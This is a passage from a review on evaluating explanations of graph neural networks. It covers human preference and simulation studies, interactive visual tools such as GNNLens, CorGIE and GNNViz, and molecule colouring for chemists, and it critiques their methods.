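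The GNN in this study recommended papers to authors. For each of 100 recommendations, a survey showed the output of PaGE-Link and of two older explainers, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which Zhang and colleagues had adapted to graphs with several kinds of nodes and edges. The survey left out the methods' names and asked for the best explanation of why the model predicts that the author will like the paper. The voters ranged from graduate students to professors and included people who knew nothing about GNNs. At least three people answered each question, for a total of 340 votes, and 78.79% of them went to PaGE-Link. Random choice would have given it 33%. (No whole number of votes out of 340 comes to exactly 78.79%, though 260 out of 330 does. The discrepancy is too small to affect the result.)

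One example from the same data makes the preference easy to understand. The model recommended a paper on planning bicycle corridors to the computer scientist Vipin Kumar. PaGE-Link explained this with a path from Kumar to one of his earlier papers, then to his co-author Shashi Shekhar, and then to the recommended paper, which Shekhar also wrote. With the same limit of three edges, the older methods often marked edges that touched neither Kumar nor the recommended paper.

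The vote therefore shows that people prefer a connected path to loose fragments, but not that PaGE-Link finds the right path. Two nodes in such a graph usually have many paths between them, and voters might have liked an arbitrary short one just as much. The data also favoured PaGE-Link, because it searches for short paths through sparsely connected nodes, and Zhang and colleagues created the "likes" links by adding one wherever such a path joined an author to a paper.

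A year later, *KGExplainer* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) copied the design of the earlier survey, with 20 predicted family relationships and four explanations of each. Its own method received 65 of 78 votes (83.3%). That left 13 votes for the other three methods, including PaGE-Link, which had won nearly four in five votes in the earlier survey. Xiang Song and Jiani Zhang worked on both papers. The predictions came from a knowledge-graph embedding, a model that learns one fixed vector for each entity, rather than from a GNN.

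Ma and colleagues argue that a single path often explains too little. Their example is the prediction that the online retailers Alibaba and JD.com are competitors. A path showing that both invest in retail doesn't establish this, but a subgraph that also places both in China is better evidence. On the family data, their subgraphs contained nearly ten edges on average at the setting with the best automatic scores, while PaGE-Link's explanations contained about three. The voters thus probably chose one of the largest explanations they were shown. If so, a sparsity score would have ranked the methods in the wrong order, at least for relationships as familiar as father and daughter.

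Neither survey let people answer "none of these", so voters who understood none of the explanations still had to choose one, and a connected drawing looks more like a reason than a scattered one does. The 79% share therefore doesn't show how many voters understood the winning explanation.

### Scoring explanations one at a time

Asking about each explanation separately avoids the forced choice but has other problems. In *xLP*, Ganesan, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) first asked annotators at IBM which explanation was better, but gave up because the answers were too subjective. The annotators preferred several explanations at once. The researchers then asked how often the annotators agreed that an explanation was accurate for the predicted link. The 100 links connected people in the kind of database that companies keep about their customers.

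| Explanation | Where it comes from | Agreement (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Link verification | text from outside the graph that mentions both people | 81 |
| Path ranking | an existing path, chosen by a separate algorithm | 63 |
| Anchors | conditions found by a simpler classifier trained on the GNN's outputs | 56 |

The annotators also saw GNNExplainer's subgraph for each link, but Ganesan and colleagues report no score for it, so the study has no result for plain subgraphs.

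The study's most useful finding is that the winning explanation was a document mentioning two people together. Such a document is evidence that the two know each other, but it explains nothing about the model, because it would be the same whatever the GNN had computed. The annotators had also seen the correct answer for every link, so they could judge whether an explanation fitted the facts without thinking about the GNN.

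The GNNs predicted links poorly. The four combinations of model and dataset scored between 0.40 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means ranking every true link above every false one. A faithful explanation of such a model would often have to be a bad reason for believing the link, so annotators who reward good reasons will mark it down.

In *PGM-Explainer*, Vu and Thai (2020) asked for scores from 0 to 10. Their method repeatedly changes the features of random nodes, records when the prediction changes, and summarises the results in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which variables depend on which and with what probabilities. In one example, the estimated chance that a node receives a certain label is 47.2% when nothing is known about its neighbours and 65.8% once the state of one particular neighbour is known. An ordinary subgraph can't show that kind of dependence.

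Ten people scored explanations of 48 graphs made from images of handwritten digits. PGM-Explainer's explanations scored much higher on average than those from SHAP and a simple gradient method. The study left out GNNExplainer because the software for this GNN could not handle edges at partial strength.

The ten participants, though, saw only a digit with two to four patches in red boxes, without the probabilities that are the point of the method. They were supposed to score how important the boxed patches were to the GNN's prediction, but nobody can tell that by looking, so they could only judge whether the patches seemed important for recognising a 7. Vu and Thai are suitably careful, and write only that their highlighted nodes are more intuitive and "might be more important" to the predictions. The study also used only graphs that the GNN had classified correctly, so it cannot show whether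 the red boxes would help anyone notice a mistake.

Sometimes participants are explicitly instructed to explain the data instead of the model's output. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) showed participants film-review sentences drawn as graphs and asked them to pick the best explanation of why each sentence's sentiment was negative or positive. For the example "is more of an ordeal than an amusement", participants were told that the graph highlighting "ordeal" could be the best choice. If a GNN had actually reacted to "more than", participants following this example would have rejected the accurate explanation.

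*SalKG* (2021), on question answering with knowledge graphs, gives more direct evidence that such judgements can miss what matters to a model. On a scale where 2 meant definitely useful, annotators rated graphs that the method had marked as either high or low in importance. The averages were 0.929 for the important graphs and 0.935 for the unimportant ones. The annotators may have been unable to tell them apart, or they may have seen too little of each graph. The planned redesign of the study was meant to fix the second problem.

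### Who answered, and who asked

In each of the votes and scoring exercises above that compared named GNN or link explainers, the people running the study had developed at least one of the explainers. Liu and colleagues also used their experiment to justify their own algorithm, which optimises the two properties they had tested. This doesn't make the results false, but the inventors chose the data, the competing methods, the wording and the number of edges shown. Hiding the methods' names only partly addresses this problem.

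The answers also depend on who gives them. In the studies that describe their participants, most are academics. Zhang et al. and Ma et al. list the voters' occupations but not how many people voted or how many of them knew the researchers. If a few of the researchers' colleagues cast most of the 78 votes on KGExplainer, the effective sample is very small. Cedro and Martens collected ratings of agreement, and three quarters of their respondents were academic machine-learning researchers. In *From Nodes to Narratives*, the method's inventors gave the scores, from 1 to 5. A few other studies included specialists, such as clinicians who used TxGNN, a model that predicts uses for drugs, and chemists who examined explanations from SEAL, a method for molecules.

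All five of the main studies also leave participants a way to answer sensibly without learning anything about the model.

| Study | Who judged | What they could go by instead |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 people who had used Google Scholar | whether two histograms look alike |
| Zhang and colleagues, PaGE-Link | students, engineers and academics, number unknown | whether the marked edges join up |
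| Ma and colleagues | students and professors, number unknown | what they know about families |
| Ganesan and colleagues | annotators, number unknown | the correct answer, which they had seen |
| Vu and Thai | 10 end users | the shape of the digit |

These are all preference studies in the broad sense, because no answer could be wrong. They are useful to a company that needs to know which explanations its customers will tolerate reading, and a method that everyone dislikes will probably go unused. But an approval rating doesn't show whether people drew the right conclusion from an explanation.

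### Can people predict the model or catch its mistakes?

A performance study gives people a task with a right answer. The most common task is forward simulation, in which people see an input and predict the model's output. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) describes such tests as nearly the only ones with human participants that measure interpretability rather than preference. For language models, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found no correlation between how plausible people found an explanation and how well it helped them predict the model's output.

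The best template comes from image classification. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and trained them to predict a classifier's answers. During training, participants saw images, the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps of the areas that mattered. They then predicted its answers to new images without heatmaps. Removing the heatmaps for the test is important because they can give away the answer. If the heatmap always highlights ears when the classifier answers "wolf", a participant can learn to recognise that answer from the heatmap alone.

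Colin and colleagues assigned about 30 people to each condition. One group received no explanations, and another received heatmaps that marked visually striking areas regardless of the classifier. The score, called utility, is the accuracy of people trained with explanations divided by the accuracy of people trained without them, combined over three sessions. A score of 1 means the explanations gave no benefit.

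| Task | Unrelated heatmaps | Six real explanation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a classifier that relied on the background | 0.95 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Telling leaves apart | 1.02 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Everyday photographs, half of them misclassified | 0.94 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

Explanations helped a great deal when the classifier relied on a simple cue that people could spot, such as snow behind the wolves. They did not help with the photographs, where users most needed to understand the mistakes. None of the automatic faithfulness measures predicted which methods would be useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that includes the same experiment, concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The unrelated heatmaps lowered scores in two of the three tasks but made almost no difference in the task with the leaves.

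Tests like this are rare for graph models. The nearest one is in *Knowledge Graph Embedding in E-commerce Applications*, for which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) worked with the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Their model predicts missing facts about products, for instance that an item of clothing suits middle-aged people, by weighing neighbouring facts in a knowledge graph. Experts have to check these predictions before they enter the company's database. Zhang, Wang and colleagues timed the experts with and without explanations. Each explanation was a few related facts, such as that the item has long sleeves and a crew neck.

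| Explanation | Precision of the experts' checks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.33% | 862.5 seconds |
| From an older model, TransE | 64.33% | 787.3 seconds |
| From the new model | 69.67% | 491.0 seconds |

The new model's explanations cut the time by 43% without changing precision, a practical benefit that would not have been visible in a preference vote. But they did not help the experts catch more errors, and the explanations from TransE may have made the checks slightly worse. The report of the experiment omits the number of experts and the number of facts, and it includes no significance test. All three precision figures are multiples of 1/300, which suggests roughly 300 judgements per setting. With so few, a drop of five points could easily be chance. The explanations were also short lists of facts, and a drawn subgraph might have taken longer to read.

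Some researchers have kept the comparison of with and without but replaced the people. *GRainsaCK* (2025), a software library for testing explanations of predicted links, asks a large language model to guess the link predictor's answer twice, once with the explanation $x$ and once without it. The score for a query $q$ is

$$F(q, x) = \mathbb{1}[S(q, x) = LP(q)] - \mathbb{1}[S(q, \emptyset) = LP(q)],$$

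where $LP(q)$ is the link predictor's answer, $S$ is the language model's guess, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. An explanation that turns a wrong guess into a right one scores 1, one that spoils a right guess scores −1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.

This formula is sensible and would work equally well with human guesses, but a language model is a doubtful substitute for people. It may have learned from its training data which film a director made, in which case even an excellent explanation scores 0. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanation altogether. The model also receives a list of edges in a prompt, which avoids the perceptual problems that a drawing poses for a person.

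Cost is a weak reason for not testing explanations on people, since Colin and colleagues put the price of testing one method on one task at about $50. In *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020), 226 people completed facts in a knowledge graph by choosing among a model's five best suggestions, while 202 others did the same task but also saw the model's confidence scores. Showing the second group a subgraph instead of the scores would have tested whether subgraph explanations help people with this task. Yet in February 2026, *GNN Explainers 2.0*, a conference tutorial by Khan, Ke and colleagues on explanations for users, still listed as open questions what makes an explanation acceptable and how explanations affect what people do.

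### A test for subgraphs

A GNN version of Colin and colleagues' experiment would need at least three separate groups of people, all studying the same graphs and seeing the model's answer to each.

| Group | What they see in addition during training |
|---|---|
| No explanation | nothing |
| Random subgraph | a random subgraph of the same size |
| Real subgraph | the explainer's output |

Everyone then predicts the model's answers to new graphs with no subgraphs marked. Comparing the second and third groups shows the value of marking the right edges. The difference between the first and second shows the effect of marking any edges at all, which could be large with graphs because even an arbitrary subgraph gives the reader less to look at. For a fair comparison, the random subgraph has to contain the target node, be connected if the real one is, and appear in the same layout. For path explanations,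 the right control is a random path of equal length between the same two nodes. This control would also settle the question that the PaGE-Link vote left open.

The group without explanations makes it possible to detect harm from them. The earlier model, for example, labels papers "physics" by the share of their citations. If an explainer kept showing a single citation, people could predict the model's labels less accurately than those who saw no explanations.

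About half the test graphs should be ones that the model gets wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, a participant who knows the subject can score 90% by giving the true answer, without having learned anything about the model. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, which is a guess, and the analysis uses one score per person, the study would need about 40 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups.

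If real subgraphs help people no more than random ones, either the explainer marked the wrong edges or people couldn't use the right ones. Researchers could tell which by using a GNN with weights set by hand, because they would know exactly which edges matter. They could also make the explanations less correct in steps. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did this with time series, giving separate groups heatmaps that overlapped with the relevant stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) offers an easier alternative for language models, in which people predict what the model will do before and after they see explanations. However, practice alone may improve the second score.

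Testing whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes requires a separate experiment with people who know the field. It should report both their overall accuracy and the share of the model's errors they catch, because overall accuracy alone can make explanations look helpful even when people miss more errors. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, experts accept 85% of its correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones, so they make the right decision in $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 78\%$ of cases. With explanations, they accept 95% of the correct predictions and 70% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy rises to $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 82\%$, but they catch only 30% of the model's errors, down from 50%.

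## What can interactive visual tools add to a static subgraph?

A static subgraph shows which nodes and edges an explainer marked, but not why it left out a particular node or what the model would predict without one of the marked edges. Since about 2020, researchers have built programs that let people filter nodes, compare predictions and edit graphs on screen. Most of these programs are for people who build models. Several do not use an explainer and instead display the graph, the predictions and the model's internal vectors side by side for the user to interpret.

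### Finding what a model's errors have in common

A developer whose model makes hundreds of mistakes has little use for hundreds of separate subgraphs. *GNNLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that helps the developer sort the mistakes into groups. It works for node classification and has five linked panels, so selecting nodes in one highlights them in the others. It also compares the GNN with two simpler models, one trained only on the edges and the other only on the node features. If the features-only model labels a node correctly and the GNN does not, the node's neighbours may have caused the error.

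In the first demonstration, a GCN sorts 7,650 photography products from Amazon into eight classes, and an edge links two products bought by the same customers. The user, a GNN researcher and co-author of the paper, began with a panel of ribbons that connect categories such as "wrong" and "class 7", with wider ribbons representing more nodes. The model misclassified 677 products, and its error rate was highest in class 7. He first suspected that class 7 had too few training examples, but class 0 was also small and the model classified most of it correctly.

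He then checked which training examples were closest to each node. For 355 of the 369 nodes in class 0, the closest examples mostly belonged to class 0 too. For 264 of the 331 nodes in class 7, they did not belong to class 7. He concluded that information from other classes was swamping class 7, and proposed penalising mistakes on it more heavily during training. The demonstration doesn't include a retrained model to test this. Still, no single subgraph could have led him to the idea, because the pattern only shows up across several hundred nodes.

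The second demonstration used a network of scientific papers. Another co-author found a paper on Boltzmann chains and hidden Markov models that the dataset labels as neural networks but the GNN had classified as probabilistic methods. He decided that the GNN was right. The dataset's label is defensible, since Boltzmann chains derive from a type of neural network, but he had still found an ambiguous case that an accuracy score counts as an error by the model.

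Jin and colleagues also interviewed 12 people from outside the team who had all used or designed GNNs. The participants watched the Amazon demonstration, followed the same steps themselves and rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement about GNNLens | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| It helps me get an overview of the data and predictions | 4.50 |
| It helps me identify error patterns | 4.25 |
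| It helps me analyse the causes of error patterns | 3.92 |
| The graph drawing is intuitive | 4.50 |
| The projection panel is intuitive | 3.83 |
| The system is easy to learn and use | 3.67 |

Participants rated GNNLens lower for analysing causes than for getting an overview, although with 12 people the difference could be chance. More importantly, nobody checked whether the causes they found were the real ones. Researchers could plant wrong labels in a dataset and count how many of these errors participants find with GNNLens and with their usual software.

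GNNLens makes a large number of predictions manageable, but it uses new symbols that the participants found slow to learn. The projection panel represents each node by a small symbol, for instance a pie chart of the three models' predictions inside a ring that shows the GNN's confidence. The panel has no room for several hundred of these symbols, so the program merges similar nodes into one symbol.

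### Comparing the graph with the model's internal map

A trained GNN computes a vector for each node, called its embedding, and nodes that the model treats alike have similar embeddings. *Visualizing Graph Neural Networks with CorGIE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a program for checking whether these similarities make sense. CorGIE projects the embeddings onto a scatterplot. The user selects a cluster of points and sees where those nodes are in the graph and which features they share.

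CorGIE also compares distances. In the graph, the distance between two nodes depends on how much their neighbourhoods overlap:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|N_u \cap N_v|}{|N_u \cup N_v|},$$

where $N_u$ is the set of nodes within a few steps of $u$. If two nodes have ten such neighbours each and share four of them, the distance is $1 - 4/16 = 0.75$. A pair of nodes that is far apart in the graph but close together in the embedding, or the reverse, deserves a closer look.

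In one example, a GNN recommended *The Return of the King* to user 5355, who had watched two films. The distance between user and film was 0.97, and pointing at one of the two films, *Suicide Squad*, showed that it shared only five viewers with the recommended film. The same recommendation to user 587 had a distance of 0.72, and the films this user had watched shared many viewers with it. Liu, Wang and colleagues judged the first recommendation poor and the second well supported. After finding many more poor ones, they concluded that the model needed work. This is a sensible way to find suspicious predictions, but a pattern in the data that supports a prediction may not be what the model used to make it.

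CorGIE's most useful idea for readability is its layout. It places the selected nodes on the left, their direct neighbours in the next column, and the neighbours' neighbours in the column after that. A node's horizontal position shows how many rounds of message passing its information needs to reach the selected nodes. The layout can still be overcrowded. In one test on a co-authorship network of about 10,000 nodes, a single column contained 6,544 nodes and the program took two minutes to draw the picture.

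Five GNN researchers, from an undergraduate to an industrial scientist, watched a 40-minute introduction and then used CorGIE for about 30 minutes. All five found the column layout intuitive. Four needed help with a menu that controls whether selecting a node also selects its neighbours. The first two used a near-final version and complained that the screen was too busy, and the designers revised it before the other three took part.

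One participant had worked with the Cora citation network for years but had never looked at the papers on the border between two classes. With CorGIE, he saw that a group of misclassified papers belonged to several classes, though most of their neighbours came from one. He concluded that more training would not help, which is plausible, but he did not test it. Another participant said that GNN researchers are not interested in the words in the Cora papers. A librarian or a scientist checking the same predictions would probably look at the words first.

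### Changing the graph and running the model again

Users can test a suspicion about an edge by deleting it. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (Singh and Mukherjea, 2025) combines GNNExplainer with a graph editor that reruns the model after every change and updates all the panels.

Their main example is node 1536 in Cora, a theory paper that a GCN misclassified as a paper on neural networks. GNNExplainer's result was almost useless because it gave all four of the paper's edges nearly the same weight, between 0.73 and 0.74. A list of neighbours was more informative. It showed that the model had also misclassified three of the four as papers on neural networks, which suggested that the error was spreading between them. When the user deleted the edge to one of the three, the prediction for node 1536 changed to "theory".

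The new prediction is a real output of the model for a graph without half-strength edges, so it avoids one weakness of GNNExplainer's mask. Its cause is less certain. With a GCN's usual weights, which count a node as its own neighbour, deleting one of four edges raises the weight of the node's own vector from 1/5 to 1/4 and the weights of the other three neighbours by about 12%. The prediction may therefore have changed because the paper's own words counted for more. Deleting the edge to the one correctly classified neighbour instead would have been a useful comparison. If that had also corrected the prediction, it would have cast doubt on the explanation in terms of spreading errors.

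Singh and Mukherjea offer only case studies as evidence for their program and write that it still needs formal user studies. The program is also slow on large graphs because it reruns everything after each edit.

Finding the right edge by hand takes luck or patience. GNNViz, from Sun, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?*, suggests the edits. If $A$ is the table of edges, the program looks for a changed table

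$$A' = A - S^- + S^+,$$

where $S^-$ marks edges to remove and $S^+$ marks edges to add. Like GNNExplainer, it first searches over values between 0 and 1 and then converts them into whole edges. The user chooses one of three goals. *Preserve* looks for a few edges that keep the prediction the same, *Promote* looks for changes that correct a wrong prediction, and *Attack* looks for changes that spoil a right one.

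The demonstration uses a model that names the objects in photographs with the help of a graph whose edges connect labels that often occur together in the training photos. For a picture of a person with a motorcycle and a handbag, the model missed the handbag and wrongly added a car. In Promote mode, GNNViz suggested an edge from "chair" to "handbag", and with this edge the model recognised the handbag. In Attack mode, adding an edge from "wine glass" to "motorcycle" and removing one from "handbag" to "person" made "wine glass" the model's top answer.

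These edits show the user how to change the prediction, but they are hardly reasons for it. The lack of an edge between chairs and handbags, for example, would be an odd explanation for why the model missed the handbag. All photos share the same graph of labels, so permanently editing it to correct one photo could change the predictions for others.

On 5,500 photos, adding up to five edges per photo raised the model's mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks correct labels above wrong ones, from 83.0% to 90.4%. Making up to five additions and five removals lowered it to 25.2%. Promote mode requires the correct labels, so it can't produce this gain on new photos. The drop is more informative because it shows how easily changing a few edges can overturn the model's predictions. Sun and colleagues intend GNNViz for people without GNN expertise, but their evidence consists of case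 studies and automatic scores like these.

### Counting small shapes

None of the tools described so far deals with the problem that the same structure can look different in every drawing. *GNNAnatomy* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by describing each graph in terms of graphlets, which are all the possible connected shapes with a few nodes. There are two graphlets with three nodes, six with four and 21 with five, so the tool summarises a graph as a list of 29 frequencies. A graphlet's frequency is its share of all the connected pieces of the same size in the graph. The four-node toy graph from the first section has three connected pieces with three nodes: the triangle A–B–C and the paths A–C–D and B–C–D. The frequency is therefore 1/3 for triangles and 2/3 for paths.

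In GNNAnatomy, the user selects a set of graphs from two classes. The tool then lists the graphlets, each with a fixed picture, ranked by how strongly their frequency correlates with the GNN's predictions. Clicking a graphlet shows a scatterplot, an estimate of how the model's confidence would change without that graphlet, and up to nine example graphs from each class. This kind of display can show users a reason such as "this class has more branching", which a single marked subgraph cannot show.

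A case study relevant to the house benchmark uses 1,000 artificial graphs, half containing a five-node house and half a five-node ring. The GNN classified all of them correctly. The triangle was the top-ranked graphlet, with a correlation of 0.79, and removing it lowered the model's confidence in the house graphs by 0.31. Lu, Li and colleagues conclude that the network uses only the triangular roof of the house.

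That may be true, but neither number establishes it. Only the house graphs contain triangles, so the predictions of any model that classifies the graphs correctly will correlate with triangles. When GNNAnatomy removes the triangle, it also removes the house, because it sets the frequency of every larger shape that contains the triangle to zero. A better test would be to run the GNN on graphs that contain a triangle but no house. GNNAnatomy also tests the removal on a second neural network, trained to imitate the GNN from the 29 frequencies, so the results depend on how accurately that network imitates the GNN.

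Frequencies can also confuse people. In a set of 188 molecules, the harmful ones tended to have more six-atom rings, but rings made up a smaller share of their six-atom pieces. The harmful molecules are larger, and the number of other six-atom pieces grows faster with size than the number of rings. Lu, Li and colleagues made a set of artificial molecules to work this out. A user who looked only at the histogram of frequencies could easily conclude that harmful molecules have fewer rings.

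Graphlets don't include node types, and the GNN in this case study did not receive the chemical elements either. GNNAnatomy gave high ranks to two shapes that match an NO₂ group, but any other atom with two branches would have counted as the same shape. The tool makes shapes comparable but leaves out the node labels that make molecules readable to chemists. The evidence for it also comes from case studies.

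### Judging recommendations

Brumar, Appleby and colleagues (2023) developed *RekomGNN* with engineers who wanted to recommend datasets and workbooks to business analysts. Their graph has 211,515 nodes and 459,150 edges, too many to draw, so RekomGNN starts from one node, such as an analyst, and lists the items the GNN recommends. A second panel compares the predicted probabilities across types of item, and a third shows how a recommendation relates to other nodes. The user can score each recommendation and export the scores to improve the model.

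The scores are necessary because there are no correct answers to check the predictions against. A good model should give a high probability to two nodes that already share an edge, but a distant item could be either an excellent suggestion or a useless one. Brumar and colleagues evaluated the program with machine-learning and software engineers and report that it helped the engineers assess the quality of the results. They deliberately designed it for engineers, and argue that a single tool for engineers and analysts would be possible but would suit neither group well.

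This solves the size problem by filtering, and tables of named items are easier to read than a large graph. But the score measures only plausibility, and it comes from the engineer rather than the analyst, who knows best whether a workbook is useful.

### Learning how the network computes

Some people struggle with explanations because they don't know what a GNN does. GNN 101, a teaching tool by Lu and colleagues, runs small trained models in a web browser. Pointing at a node highlights the neighbours whose vectors were used to compute its new one. Clicking on the node shows this calculation as a flow chart, and pointing at a symbol in the formula highlights the matching part of the chart. Users can switch between a node-link drawing and an adjacency matrix.

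The evaluation involved seven teaching assistants for courses on GNNs and seven students who knew machine learning but not GNNs. Each session lasted 30 to 50 minutes and included free exploration, a questionnaire and an interview. Eleven of the 14 participants explored without asking questions or opening the manual. All average ratings were at least 6 out of 7, though the students were generally less enthusiastic than the assistants. One student could not follow the animation of message passing until using the linked formula.

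Between August 2024 and March 2025, 976 people used the website actively, for an average of five and a half minutes, and about a third came back. These figures are good evidence of interest but not of learning, because Lu and colleagues did not measure what users had learned or compare the tool with a textbook. They considered giving the tool to only half of a class but worried about fairness. Giving the other half access a week later, after a short test, would remove most of that worry. The test could be as simple as asking which nodes can affect node A after two rounds.

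GNN 101 shows the arithmetic, including the pooling step that a marked subgraph leaves out. It does not identify what mattered for a particular prediction, and a heatmap of a node's vector is no easier to put into words than the numbers.

### Different questions for different people

The evaluations of GNNLens, CorGIE and GNN 101 had 31 outside participants in total, all of whom had worked on GNNs or studied machine learning. RekomGNN's participants were engineers. These studies therefore provide reasonable evidence that developers like such tools, but almost none about whether doctors, chemists or the public do. There are separate tools for specialists, such as DrugExplorer and TxGNN Explainer for drug researchers, and programs that colour the atoms of a molecule for chemists.

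Habibi and colleagues propose requirements for a tool that would serve a wider range of people. Its main users would be AI experts and subject experts. Its secondary users would be managers who decide whether to adopt a model, and the engineers or data scientists in between. The tool should have a display that people can understand, let them interact with it, and accept their corrections to the model or the explainer. It should also support seven kinds of question, and most of the programs above support some of them.

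| Question | What the user wants to know | Where a user could look |
|---|---|---|
| Why | the reason for a prediction | InteractiveGNNExplainer |
| Why not | the reason the model did not predict something else | GNNViz, in part |
| What if | the effect of a particular change | InteractiveGNNExplainer |
| How to | the change needed for a different prediction | GNNViz |
| What else | similar cases with similar predictions | CorGIE, GNNLens |
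| Compare in | how positive and negative examples differ in one model | GNNAnatomy |
| Compare out | how several models treat the same data | GNNLens, InteractiveGNNExplainer |

"Why not" questions have the weakest support. GNNViz can find an edge that would have produced the missing label, but the edge may not make sense as a reason, as in the chair and handbag example.

Habibi and colleagues also built two prototypes around a GNN that predicts a hardship score for each neighbourhood of Chicago. GNNExplainer marks which adjacent neighbourhoods influenced each score. The first prototype draws the result on a flat map of the city and supports only "why" questions. Like the biologists' map of biochemical pathways, it puts every node in a familiar place, so a resident can easily find Riverdale, which has one of the highest scores.

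The second is a three-dimensional graph in virtual reality. Users can turn and enlarge the graph and select several neighbourhoods to compare their explanations, and thicker edges indicate more important connections. Habibi and colleagues say it also supports "why not", "what if" and "what else" questions. This seems inconsistent with their statement that users can only select and explore, because a "what if" question requires changing the input. Neither prototype lets users correct the model, and neither had been tested when the paper came out in 2024. The team planned to evaluate its interfaces with models of internet access in Chicago. Until someone compares the two prototypes, the case for virtual reality rests on the untested idea that a third dimension makes graphs easier to follow. The map is more promising, but it only works for geographic data.

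In 2026, Khan and colleagues proposed GNN Explainers 2.0, which would adapt the explanation itself to each kind of user. Data scientists could trace a prediction layer by layer to find where an error began. People without technical training could ask questions in a familiar form, such as a search query, a "what if" or an ordinary sentence. The proposal brings together several existing methods. One of them, GVEX, produces subgraphs for single predictions and summarises them as recurring patterns, which users can search first. Another, SliceGX, explains the output of individual layers.

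A third method, SXQ, offers a choice of explanations. It keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on all measures. Suppose removing explanation A lowers the model's confidence by 0.60 and A leaves out 75% of the graph, while the figures are 0.50 and 90% for B, and 0.45 and 70% for C. SXQ drops C because A beats it on both measures. It keeps A and B because A is more faithful and B is smaller, and the user can decide which matters more.

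A data scientist can make that decision, but a doctor or loan applicant will rarely know what a confidence drop of 0.60 means, so someone else would have to decide for them. Khan and colleagues leave plain-language explanations, dialogue with the model and user feedback to future work, and their proposal includes no test of whether any group of users understands the results.

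## Can chemists read explanations drawn on molecules?

Drawings of molecules lack several of the problems that make other graphs hard to read. By convention, chemists draw molecules as structural formulas, in which lines are bonds, unlabelled corners are carbon atoms and most hydrogen atoms are left out. A benzene ring is a hexagon in nearly every drawing. Software may rotate it, but rotation made no significant difference in Miller and colleagues' experiment on recognising motifs.

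Many parts of a molecule also have names and known effects. For example, a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) attached to an aromatic ring is a familiar warning sign of mutagenicity. If an explainer marks that group in a molecule that the model labels mutagenic, a chemist can immediately see a possible reason for the label. But the formula is flat and drugs bind to proteins in three dimensions, so the drawing may not show a distance that determines whether a drug works.

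### From a score per atom to a coloured molecule

In *Coloring Molecules with Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Preclinical Relevance Assessment*, Jiménez-Luna, Skalic and colleagues (2021) coloured molecules for four properties that matter in drug development. One was whether a compound blocks hERG, a potassium channel in the heart, which can disturb the heartbeat when blocked.

An obvious way to score an atom's features is to measure how much the model's output changes when each feature changes slightly. This slope is a poor score where the output has levelled off. For example, if the output equals a feature's value up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, the slope at a feature value of 4 is zero, even though the feature produced the whole output.

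Jiménez-Luna and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope along the way from a baseline $x'$, here zero, to the actual value $x$:

$$IG(x) \approx (x - x')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{r}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x}.$$

They used $m = 50$ steps. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.25, and multiplying it by the distance of 4 gives the feature a score of 1, which is the full output.

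Three steps lead from these scores to a picture:

1. The program averages the scores of each atom's features, and does the same for each bond.
2. It gives half of every bond's score to the atom at each end. An atom with a score of 0.10 and two bonds scoring 0.04 and −0.02 ends up with 0.11.
3. It draws a circle on each atom, green for a positive score and red for a negative one. Larger scores get larger circles, and scores below 0.0001 get none.

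Green means only that an atom raises the predicted value, so in a drawing about hERG it marks an undesirable effect. Several other tools mark positive scores in red, so a chemist who switches tools could read the colours the wrong way round.

Only some of the pictures agreed with known chemistry. In one pair of compounds, adding an acidic group abolished the effect on hERG. The colouring marked that group only partly as negative, and it wrongly marked a nearby amine as lowering activity. Parts shared by two very similar molecules sometimes had different colours. Jiménez-Luna and colleagues warn that chemists cannot yet improve compounds simply by following such methods, and that interpreting them takes considerable expertise.

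Some properties also depend on the whole molecule. Permeability, for example, falls as the total polar surface area grows, and no single atom shows that total. Jiménez-Luna and colleagues gave their network four whole-molecule properties, including molecular weight, and scored them separately. This is sensible, but it makes the coloured drawing only part of the explanation.

### From atoms to fragments

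Chemists mostly think in rings and functional groups, and they usually change a molecule by replacing one of these. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner (2026), in *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, point out that a heatmap ranking carbon number 14 above carbon number 12 gives a chemist little to act on. If the two carbons belong to the same ring, the ranking doesn't show whether to keep the ring.

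Adding up the atom scores in each fragment is simple, but positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the six atoms of a ring score 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. Their sum is 0.1, so the ring looks unimportant. Ignoring the signs gives 1.1, which may make the ring look like the most important part of the molecule. Dividing by the number of atoms would change the ranking again.

Lopes Almeida and Pöhner measured the effect on BACE, a standard set of compounds tested against one enzyme. In 52% of the fragments, some atoms had positive scores and others had negative ones. The top fragment contained a feature that chemists consider important for binding in 22% to 43% of molecules, depending on how the atom scores were combined. A user who sees only the picture cannot tell which way of combining the scores produced it.

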